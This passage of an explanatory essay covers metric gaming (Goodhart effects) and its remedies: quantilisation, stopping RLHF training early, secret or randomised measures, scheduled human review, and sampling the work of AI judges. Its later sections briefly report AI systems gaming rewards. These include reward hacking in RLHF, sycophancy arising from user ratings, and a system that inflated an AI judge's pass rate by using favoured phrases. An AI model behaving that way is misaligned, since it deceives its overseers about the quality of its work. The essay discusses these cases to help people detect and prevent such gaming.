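A threshold can become a target. Manheim's draft quotes the safety specialist Steven Shorrock on limits to airline crews' working hours. Airlines began scheduling crews as close to the limit as they could, so some crews may have ended up more tired than before. Thresholds also remove any reason to improve further once they are met. Manheim blames this for the weakness of some schemes to limit carbon emissions, and suggests that a moderate tax would have kept some pressure on emitters to cut them. Thresholds therefore work better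 for outcomes where going past a certain point brings little benefit, such as the warmth of a room, than for outcomes where every improvement matters.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

Designers can also limit the search for high scores. In quantilisation, software picks at random from the high-scoring options instead of taking the top scorer. Suppose one design in 1,000 is harmful and harmful designs score near the top. Software that maximises the score may well choose a harmful design, while software that picks at random from the top tenth has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

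The method lowers the average score, and a 1 per cent risk is still too high for a system that makes thousands of serious decisions. The method also needs a pool in which harmful options are rare, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such a pool would come from. In the maths game, the six designs that people had picked for the first experiment were a pool of this kind.

A system can also stop optimising early, but this helps with only some faults in the metric. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows why, using a system with five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31 at the start. When the metric overrates two rare, poor outputs, optimisation raises the average to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40, so stopping at the peak more than doubles quality. When the metric overrates a common, worthless output, quality falls from the beginning, so it is best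 not to optimise at all.

The metric can rise whether or not quality improves, so designers need independent evidence of quality to know when to stop training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one way to get it. Developers train trial models without restraint and compare each one's score on the metric with a more trusted model's rating. They note the score at which the two begin to diverge in each trial, then train the real model only up to the lowest of those scores.

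*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector finds signs of reward hacking. In its tests on a small language model, this produced better answers than the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. But GPT-4 judged the answers, so the result depends on another proxy.

### Secret, random and after-the-fact measures

People can't aim at a measure they don't know. Manheim discusses using this by keeping the measure secret, choosing it at random, or deciding on it only after the work is done.

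Keeping a measure secret works best when everyone understands the goal, as in an exam where pupils know the subject but not the questions. If people don't understand the goal either, they have nothing to work towards. Secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded and work out why, so it suits measures that an organisation uses once and then replaces.

Choosing the measure at random makes gaming less profitable. Suppose an employee can fake a good result on any one of four measures with effort worth £400, and a good result on the measure that counts earns a £1,000 bonus. If the firm announces the measure in advance, the employee can fake it for a £600 profit. If the firm draws the measure at random after the work is finished, faking one brings an expected £250 and still costs £400. Faking all four secures the bonus but costs £1,600. An employee who does the job well should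 score well on whichever measure the firm draws.

Settling the measure after the work is done lets evaluators discard results that people have clearly gamed. But feedback comes late, and managers can choose whichever measure favours their friends. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting items on a list that everyone has seen in advance, and giving the decision to someone who isn't involved.

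All three methods conflict with fairness. A teacher scored by a secret formula can't tell what to improve or prove that the score is wrong. Tim Clifford could at least see that his rating had jumped from 6 to 96. A random draw may give two employees with identical records different bonuses. Manheim holds public authorities to a higher standard of fairness than private firms, which seems right, since people can't easily leave a court or a tax system.

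A reasonable compromise is to publish the goal, the full list of possible measures and the rule for choosing among them, and to keep secret only which measure will count. The organisation can reveal the choice afterwards and let people appeal. This gives up some protection against gaming, but people who could lose their jobs over a score have a strong claim to know how it works. Manheim supports these methods with argument and examples rather than trials, so it isn't clear how much gaming they prevent.

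Secrecy is easier to justify when software takes the test. Developers often hold back test questions so that a model can't learn the answers. Wahi adds that new questions and new judges solve different problems. New questions marked by the same judge can reveal that a system has memorised old answers, but won't reveal a trick that fools the judge every time.

Sometimes the best remedy is to stop attaching rewards to the metric. Manheim's draft suggests using performance figures to find out who is struggling and who could mentor them, rather than to decide who gets a bonus. Even this can go wrong. English schools introduced a phonics check to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, and it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

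### Reviewing the metric as well as the results

Every remedy described so far can fail in ways its designers did not foresee, so a system also needs double-loop learning, in which people correct the metric or goal itself. Lomas and colleagues distinguish "data-driven" systems, in which decisions follow from the numbers alone, from "data-informed" ones, in which people weigh the numbers against their own experience of the results. The algorithm in the maths game was data-driven. It would have become data-informed if designers had regularly played the winning versions and had been able to overrule the scores.

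Their paper ends with questions for designers. The table applies some of them to the game.

| Question | Possible answer for the maths game |
|---|---|
| What are we trying to accomplish? | Children estimate numbers more accurately |
| Which metric should decide between designs? | Fall in error on the fixed test, with a minimum of 15 estimates |
| What could we do in response to the data? | Change the target size, or withdraw a design |
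| Who is well placed to respond? | A named designer who can pause the algorithm |
| How might the metric and the goal come apart? | Children leave before the second test, or a design looks broken |

Lomas and colleagues recommend regular meetings to review whether metrics still match goals. These should be scheduled in advance, because nobody has a reason to call a meeting while the metric is rising. The team should also decide what counts as a regression before seeing the results. Rydberg warns that people who wait will find a way to explain every regression away.

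At the meeting, people need to look at the product as well as its score. For the maths game, they could play the three most popular designs for five minutes each. For a chatbot, they could read conversations that users rated highly, along with some picked at random. The random ones matter because people can't find what the rating misses by reading only top-rated conversations.

Somebody must then be able to stop the loop. This should be a named person with a working off switch, and preferably their pay shouldn't depend on the metric. Automatic stops react faster, but Airbnb found that one of the obstacles to adopting them was handing over control of its experiments. Automatic stops also respond only to known metrics, and Spotify warns that a feature that keeps triggering them may need rethinking rather than another small fix.

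Finally, the team needs an outcome measurement that the system never optimises. Each term, the game's designers could ask a few schools to give pupils a written test on fractions and keep the results away from the algorithm. If scores in the game rose for a year and the written results did not, the metric would be the likely cause. The measurement loses its value if the team starts using it to choose designs. Wahi points out that even a summary result leaks information to a system when people repeatedly use it to decide what to keep, so an evaluation may need a final set of questions that nobody has used.

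Spotify's *Beyond Winning* proposes safeguards for the company's own measure of its testing programme. That measure, the learning rate, is the share of experiments from which the company learns something useful, and it averages 64 per cent. A team could raise its rate by declaring that only large effects matter, because more tests would then count as having enough data. The paper therefore proposes also tracking other measures, including the precision of the results and the number of experiments completed. It reports that adding reviewers can greatly improve a team's learning rate, but gives no figures. Lomas and colleagues drew their recommendations from experience and did not test them, so the case for scheduled reviews rests more on failures that reviews might have prevented than on proof that they work.

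### Can only people check a metric against its purpose?

Lomas and colleagues argue that no computer program alone can replace people's ability to judge a system as a whole. They write, "Only humans can sit around and ask: 'Should this really be our goal?'"

The best support for this comes from cases where nobody had written the goal down. No program could have checked how the submarine looked, because the designers had not yet made appearance a requirement. OpenAI's testers likewise vaguely sensed a problem that no evaluation covered.

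But people's judgement can be wrong too, and it needs data to correct it. The thumbs-up ratings that probably made ChatGPT more sycophantic were human judgements. Doctors who reviewed the health-cost algorithm's choices did little to correct them. At Spotify, somebody believed in nearly every change that reached a test, yet in the two divisions that run most of the experiments, only about 12 per cent produced a clear improvement, though some of the changes were technical and not meant to improve anything.

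People also can't check every result. Spotify ran 520 experiments on its mobile home screen in one year, and companies that use AI agents may need to grade thousands of attempts at a task. Many companies therefore use a language model to do the grading.

Quinn and colleagues note that AI judges tend to favour long, fluent answers and their own writing. This is dangerous because wrongly passing bad work can put a broken agent into use, whereas wrongly failing good work only means another attempt. Their improved instructions made the judge pass fewer failed attempts, but its overall agreement with the true results did not improve significantly.

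Optimisation makes these weaknesses worse. Wahi describes a working system that identified defects and explained its findings to an AI judge. A change to the system's instructions raised the judge's pass rate for the explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent because the system had begun using words the judge scored highly. The defects it reported were no more likely to be real. A panel of judges may not solve this, since they can all score the same phrases highly. Wahi also describes a tripwire, a question whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives that answer may have found the answer key, so giving it triggers an investigation.

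A current language model can give sensible reasons to doubt minutes played as a measure of a maths game's success, so the claim that only people can question a goal now looks too strong. People should still choose the goal, however. For example, the decision whether a school should put test scores before wellbeing belongs to the people who will live with the result, even if a program can argue both sides well.

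AI judges can review everything while people check a sample, but the choice of sample matters. Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 pieces of work, of which 500 are failures, and wrongly passes 11.5 per cent of the failures, the rate that Quinn and colleagues achieved. People who check only the rejected work will never see the roughly 58 failures that the judge passed.

If people also check 200 of the passes at random, they can expect to find about one that should have failed. A sample of 200 is too small to measure the judge's error rate when failures are that rare, but it is large enough to show a sharp rise. If the system learned to use phrases that make the judge more likely to pass its work, and a tenth of all passes should have failed, people would find about 20 failures in the same number of checks.
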